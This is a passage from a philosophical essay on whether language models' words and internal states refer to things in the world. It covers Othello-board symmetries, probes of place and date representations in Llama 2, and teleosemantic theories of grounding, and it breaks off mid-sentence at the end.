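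They count the names a model invents as some evidence for attitudes, but not as proof. They also have some sympathy with a different response, that most of a model's text is meaningful but the names it invents don't refer to anyone.

For an interpretationist, a probe could neither establish nor rule out that a model intends to refer to someone. Other theories of intention require an internal state with the right effects, and the case of Marion Starlight suggests a way to test for one. GPT-4's description fits Robespierre, but it also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just fairly well, since he sat on the same committee and died on the same day. Researchers could look for a state that ties the new name to one of the two men while a model is writing the description, then edit that state and ask where Marion Starlight was born. If the answer changed from Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, to Decize,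 Saint-Just's, that would be good evidence that the state connects the name with one man and not the other.

A thorough search that found no such state would also be informative. The model might have produced a plausible biography of a revolutionary without picking out any particular person. "Marion Starlight" would then be more like the name of a character in a novel, even if a reader could match the description to a real person.

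Even with a positive result, part of the connection between the name and the person would lie outside the model. The experiment would show that "Marion Starlight" takes its reference from whatever "Robespierre" refers to, but not what that is. On Twin Earth, the experiment would give the same result, but the new name would refer to that planet's Robespierre.

### What a word refers to and what a speaker refers to

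The experiment on Marion Starlight is about how the model uses a name, which may differ from what the name refers to. Kripke illustrated this distinction with two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but the speakers are talking about Smith. Philosophers call the first relation semantic reference and the second speaker's reference.

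Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to a model's words, and so does Koch. He says his conclusion would fit either the view that a model's words can refer although the model itself refers to nothing, or the view that the model always refers to whatever its words refer to. He leans towards the second view but doesn't argue for it.

That view rules out mistakes like the one about Jones, but researchers could look for them. Suppose a text describes two neighbours, Smith, who rakes his leaves every Sunday, and Jones, who never does. A model then outputs "Jones is raking the leaves again". It may have linked the raking to the wrong man, or it may have linked it to Smith and produced the wrong name. Feng and colleagues' method for reading which property belongs to which person could help distinguish these cases, and researchers could edit the link to Smith to test whether it guides the rest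 of the answer. If it does, the output would resemble a slip of the tongue, because the name refers to Jones while the model is tracking Smith. Whether this counts as referring to Smith depends on whether speaker's reference requires an intention towards an audience, which this experiment doesn't test.

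## Testing whether matching structure fixes what is represented

The accounts of reference so far connect a word with a thing through the word's history or a speaker's intention. Some researchers rely on neither. They find that the layout of a model's internal states matches the layout of something in the world, and infer that the states are about that thing. If the inference is sound, a probe could show what a model's states are about without anyone asking where the training text came from.

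The match they have in mind is an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations. Suppose h pairs each internal state with a thing. The pairing is an isomorphism if, for any two states s and t,

s and t stand in relation R* if and only if h(s) and h(t) stand in relation R

R* might be "lies close to" in activation space, and R might be "is next to" on a game board. The two relations can be of quite different kinds, as when a graph uses height on the page to show temperature.

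### Søgaard's case for grounding by isomorphism

Søgaard used matches of this kind to answer the octopus argument in 2023. He argued that the way people use words reflects the world they live in, which is much the same whether we sample it through English, another language or pictures. A model trained on text should therefore arrange its words in roughly the same shape as an arrangement of things drawn from another source. Someone could then align the two arrangements to find which word goes with which thing, matching "coconut" to coconuts even though nobody had ever shown the octopus one.

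To test such a match, researchers treat each word's activations as a point in a space. They collect these points in a table X and the points from the other source in a table Z, and they look for the rotation W that brings the two closest together:

choose W to minimise ‖WX − Z‖

A rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so it can bring the two sets together only if they already have similar shapes.

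Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how Abdou, Søgaard and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard coordinate system for colours. The similarities and differences between the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" mirrored those between the colours to a modest but statistically significant degree.

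Søgaard's group also compared language models with the human brain. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans of people taking in stories, including a part of *Harry Potter*. (Jiaang Li is not the Li of the Othello or the beaker experiments.) The researchers fitted a map from the scans to the activations of 14 language models, then used it to identify which of 1,291 words a person had been reading at a given moment. At best, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates about a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent by chance and 6.4 per cent for an older method of representing words. The match improved as the models grew. However, a match with how people's brains respond to words is still a step away from a match with the things the words are about.

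*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can align the representation spaces learned by separate text and image models, and it presents this as a reply to the octopus argument.

Jiaang Li's group fitted their map on about 950 examples in which they already knew which word went with which scan. Success on further words shows that the two spaces have similar shapes, but the examples supplied the first connections between them. The octopus has no such examples, so to answer Bender and Koller, Søgaard needs a method that finds the pairing from the shapes alone.

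### Seven models and a claim of 99 per cent

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yifei Yuan and Søgaard, claims to have such a result. They trained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to the much larger Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. After training on the full set of more than 20 million random games, each model ranked an illegal move highest less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3 to 6 per cent.

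They report that the models reach "up to 99% accuracy" in unsupervised grounding, which they explain as identifying the right positions on a board without training examples that link moves to a board. They call this a counterexample to two claims. One is Bender and Koller's, which they take to be that a model trained on a single kind of data can't answer questions about pictures. The other comes from the symbol grounding problem, set out in 1990 by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how a system's symbols could be connected with things and not only with more symbols.

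The 99 per cent figure appears in the paper's abstract and introduction but in none of its tables. The table on alignment compares the models with one another. Yuan and Søgaard took activations from the last layer of two models and looked for a map between them. In one version of the test, they paired activations from the same point in the same game. In the other, they trained a second network to identify which model an activation came from, and adjusted the map until that network could no longer do so. The average similarity of the mapped activations ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, depending on the models and the data.

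This is evidence that different models arrive at similar arrangements. But two models' arrangements can match while neither is connected to a board, just as two copies of a coded message can match when nobody knows the code. The arrangements can match even when the models play badly. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games their preferred move was illegal between about 27 and 38 per cent of the time.

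Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which tokens have similar representations. In the examples they show from their two best models, the token closest to the predicted move was the one for an adjacent square. This is some evidence that the representations reflect the board's layout, since nothing in a token's code indicates which squares are neighbours. Whether the layout also determines which token names which square depends on how many ways of pairing tokens with squares would fit it equally well.

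### How to make another match

There is a simple recipe for producing rival pairings. Take any one-to-one pairing π of the things in the world with other things, or with the same things in a different order. Then define a new relation that holds between the partners of any two things that stood in the old one:

R_π = { (π(a), π(b)) : a and b stand in R }

R_π is defined so that π(a) and π(b) stand in R_π if and only if a and b stand in R. So if h was an isomorphism for R, then h followed by π is an isomorphism for R_π, and every structural fact about the old match is also true of the new one. *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh, 2016) calls this the "Push-Through Construction" and describes the result as trivial.

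The mathematician Max Newman made a similar point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view of our knowledge of the external world. Suppose three internal states lie at distances in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, and a village has a church, a mill and a bridge that are two, three and four kilometres apart. We could say that the states map the village. But we could also pair them with a teapot, a shoe and the Moon, and define a relation that puts these "two", "three" and "four" apart. If we claim only that some relation with the right structure exists, we have said little more than that there are three things.

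Hilary Putnam applied the construction to language. If there are exactly as many cats as cherries, π can swap every cat with a cherry. We can then reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries, and use π to reinterpret every other word in the same way. "A cat is asleep" is now true if the reinterpreted "asleep" applies to some cherry, and it applies to a cherry exactly when the cat it was swapped with is asleep. Every sentence keeps its truth value, although the words now refer to different things. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences can't by itself determine what our words refer to, and asked what else could.

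A defender of grounding by isomorphism can object that "schmistance" between a teapot and the Moon isn't a real relation, and can make this objection precise by fixing the relations in advance. Jiaang Li and colleagues answer Newman in this way. In their experiment, the relation on each side is similarity between measured points, so they can't invent a new one to make the match succeed, and the match could have failed. This is a good answer to Newman, but it doesn't help in cases like Othello, where some reordering of the things leaves the natural relations exactly as they were, because R_π is then the same relation as R and not an invented one.

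### Two players who never meet

Suppose Ruth and Tom play Othello by post. Ruth follows the usual notation, in which "D3" means column D, row 3. Tom mistakenly reads the letter as the row and the number as the column, so when Ruth writes "D3", he puts the disc on the square she calls C4. His starting position looks right, because swapping rows and columns leaves the four central discs unchanged. Every move that is legal on Ruth's board is also legal on his and flips the corresponding discs, so his board stays a mirror image of hers and they could play for years without noticing the mistake.

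A square board has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Four of them leave the starting position unchanged, and the other four swap the colours of its discs. The table shows what each of the first four does to Black's opening move and White's possible replies, where x is the column and y is the row, both numbered from 1 to 8.

| Reading of the notation | Column x, row y becomes | "D3" names | White's replies "C3", "C5", "E3" name |
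|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | x, y | D3 | C3, C5, E3 |
| Reflected in the diagonal from A1 to H8 (Tom's) | y, x | C4 | C3, E3, C5 |
| Turned through 180 degrees | 9 − x, 9 − y | E6 | F6, F4, D6 |
| Reflected in the diagonal from A8 to H1 | 9 − y, 9 − x | F5 | F6, D6, F4 |

D3, C4, E6 and F5 are Black's four legal openings, so the symmetries map the openings onto one another. (With the central discs the other way round, the openings are C5, D6, E3 and F4, and the argument is the same.)

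Now consider a learner that knows the rules of Othello and sees only transcripts of random legal games. It has to work out which square each token names. Because the program chooses at random among the legal moves, the probability of a transcript is

P(transcript) = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/n_T

where n₁ is the number of legal moves at the start, n₂ is the number after one move, and so on. The opening contributes 1/4 and the reply 1/3. A symmetry carries the legal moves in one position to the legal moves in its mirror image, so it never changes how many there are. For a reading φ of the tokens and a symmetry σ, therefore,

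P(transcripts | φ) / P(transcripts | φ followed by σ) = 1

The ratio is 1 for one transcript and for 20 million, so no amount of random play can favour Ruth's reading over Tom's.

The learner can still infer a great deal from the transcripts. There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to pair sixty tokens with sixty squares, and nearly all of them would soon make some recorded move illegal. The structure of the game narrows these to a handful but can't single one out.

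The same is true of the probe evidence, because a program supplied the true boards used to train the probes. If the program had used Tom's reading, it would have recorded a mirror image of every board. The probe for C4 would then have received the labels that originally went to the probe for D3, and would have been just as accurate as that probe was. Edits to the board would have worked equally well. The conventional notation came from the researchers, who had good reason to use it.

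This creates a problem for the claim of 99 per cent accuracy in naming squares, at least for random games. A method that recovered the layout perfectly but had no other information would have a one in four chance of choosing the conventional labelling. If it chose a reflection, it would correctly name only the six of the sixty playable squares that lie on the line of reflection, and if it chose the half turn, it would name every square incorrectly. A score near 99 per cent would therefore need either extra information or a scoring rule that counts mirror images as correct. Yuan and Søgaard mention that the board looks the same after rotation, but only as a reason why long sequences of moves are hard to predict.

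Championship games might contain extra information. If players usually opened on one square out of habit, its token would be more frequent than those for the other three openings. To use this, the learner would need information from elsewhere about which square players favour, since that is a fact about people and their boards.

### The same game in a scrambled code

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separate the structure of Othello from its notation in *MetaOthello*. They trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on pairs of related games. One game, Iago, has exactly the same rules as classic Othello but a scrambled one-to-one mapping from tokens to moves, so a token that stands for one square in the classic game generally stands for another in Iago.

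They trained one network on 20 million random games of each kind, and it learned to play both almost perfectly. They then trained a linear probe for each game. Each probe has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. To compare the two probes, they measured the similarity between the direction for, say, "C3 is mine" in the classic game and the direction for the same state of the same square in Iago. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

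| Comparison | Before rotation | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Othello and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomised probe directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The two boards look unrelated before rotation. After one rotation of the whole set of directions at each layer, they are almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.98. A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to bring even random directions to an average similarity of 0.68, but 0.98 is well above that baseline, so the two boards do share a shape.

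Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the network could use the rotated states. They estimated a single rotation for all the layers from matching pairs of classic and Iago activations. Then they gave the network a classic game, rotated the activations at one layer, and scored how well it predicted the corresponding Iago moves, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, meaning the network was confidently wrong. With the rotation at any of the first seven layers, its predictions were nearly perfect.

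This is strong evidence that the network learned a structure that doesn't depend on which tokens carry it. The researchers decided which square each token names when they wrote the scrambling function, so the result can't be evidence that the structure determines this. They used the function again to pair each square in the classic game with the same square in Iago before looking for the rotation.

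They could check how much this pairing contributed by deliberately pairing each classic square with its reflection in Iago, as Tom would, and fitting the rotation again. If the similarity stayed near 0.98, the shape of the representation would fit Tom's and Ruth's readings equally well. If it fell, the network's layout would be asymmetric. Since random games contain no asymmetry, it would have to come from somewhere else, such as the network's random starting weights, and it would be no guide to the real notation.

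### Causes and lopsided worlds

Putnam's critics reply that reference depends on causes. People say "cat" because of cats, not cherries, so a reading on which the word refers to cherries is wrong even if it keeps every sentence true. Putnam answered that "reference depends on causes" is one more sentence, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. Button and Walsh report that many philosophers reject this answer. If causes do fix reference, someone who reinterprets the word "cause" has misinterpreted it.

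Causes would also settle the matter between Ruth and Tom if they played at a real board. A transcript contains "D3" because someone put a disc on a particular square and wrote down its name. But for a text-trained network, that cause lies in the history of the transcript, so this is the externalist's answer again. That history, rather than the matching structure, then fixes the reference.

The appeal to causes may not help with games that a program generated. Button and Walsh point out that the permutation argument is harder to answer in mathematics, since it is unclear what could connect the numeral "27" with one abstract object. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that only a number's relations to other numbers matter in arithmetic. Someone could say the same about an Othello board in a computer. On this view, a network that has the layout right up to reflection has learned everything about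 the game. It lacks only a connection with the boards that people draw and label, which it doesn't need in order to play.

Søgaard's defenders have a different reply, that the real world is less symmetrical than a game board. If a church, a mill and a bridge were all three kilometres apart, all six ways of pairing them with three of a model's states would preserve the distances. If the distances were two, three and four kilometres, only one would. Cities, animals and colours stand in many irregular relations, so the more of these a model captures, the fewer alternative pairings will preserve them. This is the best reason to think that ordinary text could fix what a model represents, even though Othello transcripts can't.

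The reply works for choosing among the members of a given set if the match is close. But the actual matches between models and colours or brains are only partial, and several pairings may fit a rough match about equally well. The reply works less well for choosing the set itself, because another village might have three buildings at the same distances, just as Twin Earth has its own Paris at the same place on its map.

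Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, takes this last point much further. He imagines two communities, such as humans and a species of intelligent ants, that share no concepts but have the same number of them, the same words for them, and the same probabilities for which word follows which. A model trained on those probabilities couldn't determine whether a word belongs with the human concept or the ant concept, and Nissani concludes that language models can't understand their words at all.

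Nissani's argument depends on such a pair of communities being possible. He infers this from the principle that what exists is possible. Since one community has these word patterns, he reasons, another could have them too. But the patterns partly reflect what the world is like, so their existence in one world doesn't show that they could arise in a completely different one. Twin Earth avoids this difficulty because the two planets are alike in almost every respect. Nissani's conclusion is also too broad. Ambiguity about which world a text describes need not prevent a model from tracking what happens in that world, as when it works out that a beaker is empty.

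### Whether the match explains success

Williams accepts that matching structures are easy to find and asks what would make one count as a representation. Philosophers who base representation on structure broadly agree that the system has to exploit the match, so that the match explains how the system succeeds at some task. Williams divides this condition into two parts, and a match has to satisfy both.

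A system is causally sensitive to its internal relations if its processing responds to them. Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick offer evidence that language models do respond to some internal relations. When a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, one of its layers adds a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing a different country, it often moved the model towards answering with that country's capital, though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

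A structural match is success-relevant if the system does better because its internal relations match the relations among those particular things. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might well use the distances between its activity patterns, but the asteroids don't help explain how it catches flies.

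For a text-trained model, the serious alternative to representing the world is representing patterns in the text. The arrangement of colour words inside a model matches the arrangement of colours, but this may be only because people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that match the colours. The model might be relying on the match with those patterns of use, with the match to the colours as a side effect.

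Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a match with the world or a match with text. It needs cases where the two differ, and he suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and in a separate run adjust it to fit the most common pairs in text. The change that improves the model's performance more would indicate which match the model exploits.

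Whether a model performs well depends on its task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about which word people were likely to write next. Williams holds that a model's training determines its task, so he would judge a model trained only to predict the next token by how probable its output is, and one further trained on human ratings by how truthful it is. A model trained only on prediction could still exploit a match between its internal structure and the real capitals, if representing the facts helped it predict what people write.

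Williams finds part of this experiment in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, and pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams objects that the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text. He also objects that they didn't compare the effect with that of a rival match. The study is good evidence that the models' answers are causally sensitive to these activations, but weaker evidence that the models exploit a match with the Earth's surface.

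Othello-GPT does well on both of Williams's questions. Edits to its board change its moves, and its success depends on how well the board matches the true position. But his experiment can't distinguish between Ruth's reading and Tom's. As he notes, it requires rival structures that differ enough for researchers to improve the match with one without improving the match with the other. Here, any change that brings the network's board closer to Ruth's brings it closer to Tom's reflection of Ruth's board by the same amount.

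A task that goes beyond the transcripts could separate the four readings. Suppose someone photographs an unlabelled board, fixed the usual way up, and points to the square that players call D3. Even if the network could take in the photograph, the transcripts would only narrow the name to four tokens, with no reason to prefer any of them. If we then told it the answer, it could work out the names of all the other squares, because only one of the four readings puts "D3" there. Naming a square on a diagonal, such as C3, would leave two readings open.

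## Deciding whether a model's internal states are about the actual world

Suppose a probe recovers Lyon's approximate coordinates, 46 degrees north and 5 degrees east, from the activations that a language model computes on the word "Lyon". The word may refer to the city because people have passed the name on to one another, but that history doesn't directly explain what the activations are about, because each network develops its own during training. If the activations are about Lyon, some relation between the network and the city has to explain why. The mirrored Othello boards show that a matching layout isn't enough by itself.

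### Places and dates in Llama 2

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a widely cited study that looked for representations of real places inside language models. They collected the names and coordinates of about 40,000 places around the world, with smaller sets for the United States and New York City. Three more sets had dates: the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. They gave each name or headline to models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and recorded the activations on its last token.

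They then fitted linear probes. If each row of a table A holds the activations for one place, and the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, the probe is the table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names they had left out of the fitting, using

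R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

For the world places, the probe on the largest model scored about 0.91, where always guessing the average position would score 0. The typical error is about three-tenths of the spread in the true coordinates (√0.09), which is small enough to separate continents but may not be enough to separate neighbouring towns. A non-linear probe scored only slightly higher. Scores were above 0.8 for years of death but below 0.5 for places within New York City.

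Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text before each name. Asking for the place's location made little difference, but putting random tokens before the name lowered the probes' scores. When they fitted the probes without whole countries, states or centuries, accuracy on the missing data fell, particularly for places. The probes still tended to put a missing region in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned the relative positions of places and the probe had learned to convert these into degrees.

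They also found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and whose activity varies with a place's location or a work's date. Training had produced these neurons before anyone fitted a probe, so they are some evidence that the network itself uses the coordinates. Later experiments that edited models' internal states are better evidence. Chen and colleagues used such edits to make models misname a city's country. Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui reported in 2024 that pushing activations along one direction made a model give later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper.

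Other work makes the finding less surprising by showing that a readable map doesn't require a very capable model. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that American cities near each other appear in similar contexts in newspapers, so a simple statistical method could estimate their positions from text. Nathan Godey and colleagues found in 2024 that even tiny language models carry geographical information, and that larger ones keep the geographical bias of their training data.

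### What an atlas adds

Lyon's position doesn't depend on the text, unlike the correct board in a generated game of Othello, so a match between the model's activations and an atlas needs a causal explanation. The city's position affected which rivers, railways and neighbouring towns people mentioned with it, and training encoded those patterns in the weights. If Lyon had been on the Atlantic coast, people would have written about its harbour and beaches, and the model's activations would have been different. The Othello games were randomly generated, so no physical board affected the transcripts. Tens of thousands of places would be very unlikely to line up with their true coordinates if the text carried no information about geography, so the match is strong evidence of a link between the activations and the Earth.

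A state can depend on a thing without being about it. For example, the depth of a puddle depends on how much rain fell, but we wouldn't say the puddle represents the rainfall.

### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) set out what more an internal state would need in order to be about the actual world. They revised the paper in 2025, and a journal published the final version in February 2026. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

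Researchers use the word "grounding" for five different connections:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Lyon" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | The representation of a word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the feel of kicking one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
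| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a conversation | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | A diagnostic program looking up symptoms in a set of medical rules |

Harnad argued that a learner who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same difficulty affects every kind of grounding except the referential kind. Linking "football" with the feel of a kick connects one internal state with another, which leaves the question of what makes the second state about footballs. The same question arises for the entries in a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in the inferences they permit.

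Rhee writes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) that sensorimotor grounding can also mean direct contact between a system's sensors and the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a system needs such contact for its states to be about things.

### Information and function

Their account draws on teleosemantics, a group of theories that explain what a state is about by what it is for. A state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions:

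- Information: the state stands in a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that it carries information about it.
- Function: a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, so that

P(fire | smoke) > P(fire)

The causal chain can be long. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human writing can connect a model to enriched uranium, just as it connects most people to it. They add that the system has to use the information.

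The function condition explains how a state can be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Certain cells in the brain's visual cortex have the function of detecting edges in the same sense. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, and these cells respond although there is no edge. The response is a mistake because the cells' function is to detect edges.

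A probe that recovers Lyon's coordinates is evidence for the information condition, and an edit that changes the model's answer about Lyon is evidence that the model uses the information. The function condition concerns why training kept the state, and neither result shows that. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary network called Swamp LLM, whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. As with the models on the two planets, every probe and edit would give the same results on Swamp LLM as on the trained model. But no text has influenced Swamp LLM, so its states have no causal links with the world and no functions.

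Even for the information condition, then, a probe shows only that a model's states match the world. We infer the causal link because we know that people wrote the training text. In a second imaginary case, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also had feedback training. The text-only model's states have causal links with the world, but they lack any function that only feedback could have given them.

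The word "Peano" in a model's output can refer to Peano even if the model stores nothing accurate about him. But an internal state can represent Lyon's position only if something in the model's activations varies with where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a state of this kind, although a probe might fail to find such a state even if it exists.

### Where a function could come from

The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction may also serve functions that concern the world, and their main argument appeals to feedback training. One method of training a chat model on human comparisons between answers, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to reduce

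loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the better answer more likely and the worse answer less likely.

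Suppose judges prefer the more accurate answer. Between "The Rhône flows through Lyon" and "The Loire flows through Lyon", they choose the first because of where the rivers run. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states which help the model answer accurately persist because they carry information about the world, and therefore have the function of carrying it. The states keep this function even when the model makes mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

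The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback training is too marginal to determine whether a model's internal states are about things, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output doesn't show whether a system has such states, because simple animals have them and a system could in principle produce impressive text without them.

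Timing is a more serious problem for the place findings. Gurnee and Tegmark found coordinates in Llama 2 models that had learned only to predict text, so feedback training can't have produced them and could only have preserved or strengthened them. To test this, researchers could train some copies of a model on judgements of accuracy and others on preferences assigned at random, then compare how much the models' answers depend on the coordinates. If the two groups didn't differ, a defender of the selection argument would have to explain why coordinates that merely survive feedback training count as selected by it.

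Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough to make a model's internal states about the world. There are many more ways of describing the world than there are states of the world to describe, so tracking the states may take less storage than memorising the descriptions. For example, storing the distance between every pair of 40,000 places would take about 800 million numbers (40,000 × 39,999 / 2). Storing their coordinates takes 80,000, and the distances can be calculated from those. Training to reduce loss therefore favours coordinates when a network has a limited number of weights.

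Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example for this argument is Othello-GPT. Its internal board states persisted in training because they helped it predict legal moves, and whether a state is correct depends on the position in the game. They count this as a function that goes beyond language. They think ordinary text can produce such functions only in limited domains, because it has few rigid rules. They are equally cautious in their 2026 summary of the published paper.

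The function of Othello-GPT's internal states is fairly clear, but because a program generated its games, there is little for the states to be about except positions in those games. Lyon certainly exists, but the function of a model's state for its location is less clear. As the example of Poland's capital showed, prediction rewards agreement with what people write, even when they are wrong, so someone could say that the state's function is to track what people write about places. Someone who thinks the state is about the city itself can reply that writers mostly agree because of where the places actually are, so the real locations explain why the state was useful. Williams's proposal to improve a model's match with the world and its match with the text in separate runs could help decide between these views.

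Learning within a prompt is the most doubtful source. If a prompt pairs a few colour words with the numbers screens use to mix those colours, a model can often give suitable numbers for another colour word, although its weights don't change. In their 2025 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as part of the argument from prediction training. They cite evidence that the network carries out a kind of optimisation while it processes the examples, and suggest that this could select activations for a task about actual colours. But the activations are new with each prompt, so they have hardly any history that could give them a function. In their 2026 post for the Brains Blog, a philosophy site, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the arguments from feedback and from prediction training but don't mention learning within a prompt.

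### Whether borrowed contact is enough

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) responds to the 2025 version, although its journal issue is dated 2023. Cojocariu accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but argues that it selects those that help the model produce suitable text. By contrast, a frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so its environment selects states that track flies. The judges in feedback training do know about the world, but only their verdicts on pieces of text reach the model. The formula above supports his argument, because the world affects the loss only through a judge's choice of the better answer.

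Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, since they stop firing if we take it away. A model's activations for the word "fire" have only causal ancestry in real fires. Those fires long ago influenced what people wrote, but no fire controls the activations as the model processes the word. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is a deadly vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by settlers.

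The Mars case shows that the model's states don't follow changes in its surroundings, but they could still be about something. An atlas of France is still about France after someone takes it to Mars. The model's advice about fresh air is a mistake only if it concerns the settlers' surroundings. Coupling also seems unnecessary for people, who can think about Napoleon although nothing he does now affects their thoughts.

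The objection about judges is harder to answer. If every judge wrongly believed that the Loire flows through Lyon, training would favour the wrong river, whereas a frog's success in catching a fly doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that schoolchildren depend on their teachers in the same way, and that judges' beliefs are mostly accurate because judges live in the world. Cojocariu would reply that children meet many things for themselves before they learn from books. In his view, a child's encounters with cats connect her with cats before she learns the word, and words alone can't create that connection afterwards. The dispute is therefore about whether every chain of learning has to begin with the learner's own encounters or can begin with other people's.

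Someone could also object that the two conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asks how a language model differs. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that simple devices have states about things like temperature, because they distinguish having such states from having a mind. They hold that edge-detecting cells represent edges without understanding anything about them.

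### A hook or a profile

Rhee accepts that contact through text can be enough for a limited kind of reference, but finds Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference too thin. They describe representations as "hooking onto" things, a phrase Rhee thinks encourages us to picture a single line from one expression to one object. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and corrections that together lead to one thing. For example, a speaker who refers to Paris can usually tell the French capital from the town in Texas, accept corrections and keep talking about the right one.

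Rhee also objects that the theory leaves out how vectors carry this structure. In Rhee's account, people's dealings with the world shape language, language shapes the training data, and training turns the relations between words into numerical relations spread over many weights and activations. A model can therefore have a derivative form of reference without perception, memories of events or understanding.

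This criticism affects how we read the place findings, because two coordinates are a small part of a profile and many places near Lyon have almost the same ones. A more demanding test would check whether "Paris" gets different coordinates after a sentence about Texas, and whether changing a city's coordinates in the model also changes what it outputs about the city's climate, time zone and neighbours. But Rhee's account would also have to explain how a profile with many errors still picks out one thing. For example, Luke's beliefs about Peano fit Gödel better than they fit Peano, and Rhee accepts that the history of a word matters in such cases.

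### Several theories at once

In their 2024 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider teleosemantic theories of representation alongside informational, causal and structural ones, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each. They draw on interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and conclude that models have robust internal representations. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

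This strategy is attractive because philosophers haven't agreed on a theory. However, each theory needs its own evidence, and a successful probe doesn't count equally for all of them:

| Theory | What makes a state about Lyon | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | It carries information about Lyon | Probes |
| Causal | Lyon is its cause, in the right way | The history of the training text |
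| Structural | The system exploits a match between its states and actual places | Edits, and comparisons with rival matches |
| Teleosemantic | Training selected it for carrying information about Lyon | Records of what each stage of training rewarded |

Lyon considers the informational condition the best supported. A model that only tracks patterns in text could also explain the evidence for the structural and teleosemantic conditions.

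### Training on the results of actions

A model that learns from what its actions bring about may meet the function condition more easily. Suppose a model edits a program and runs its tests, and receives

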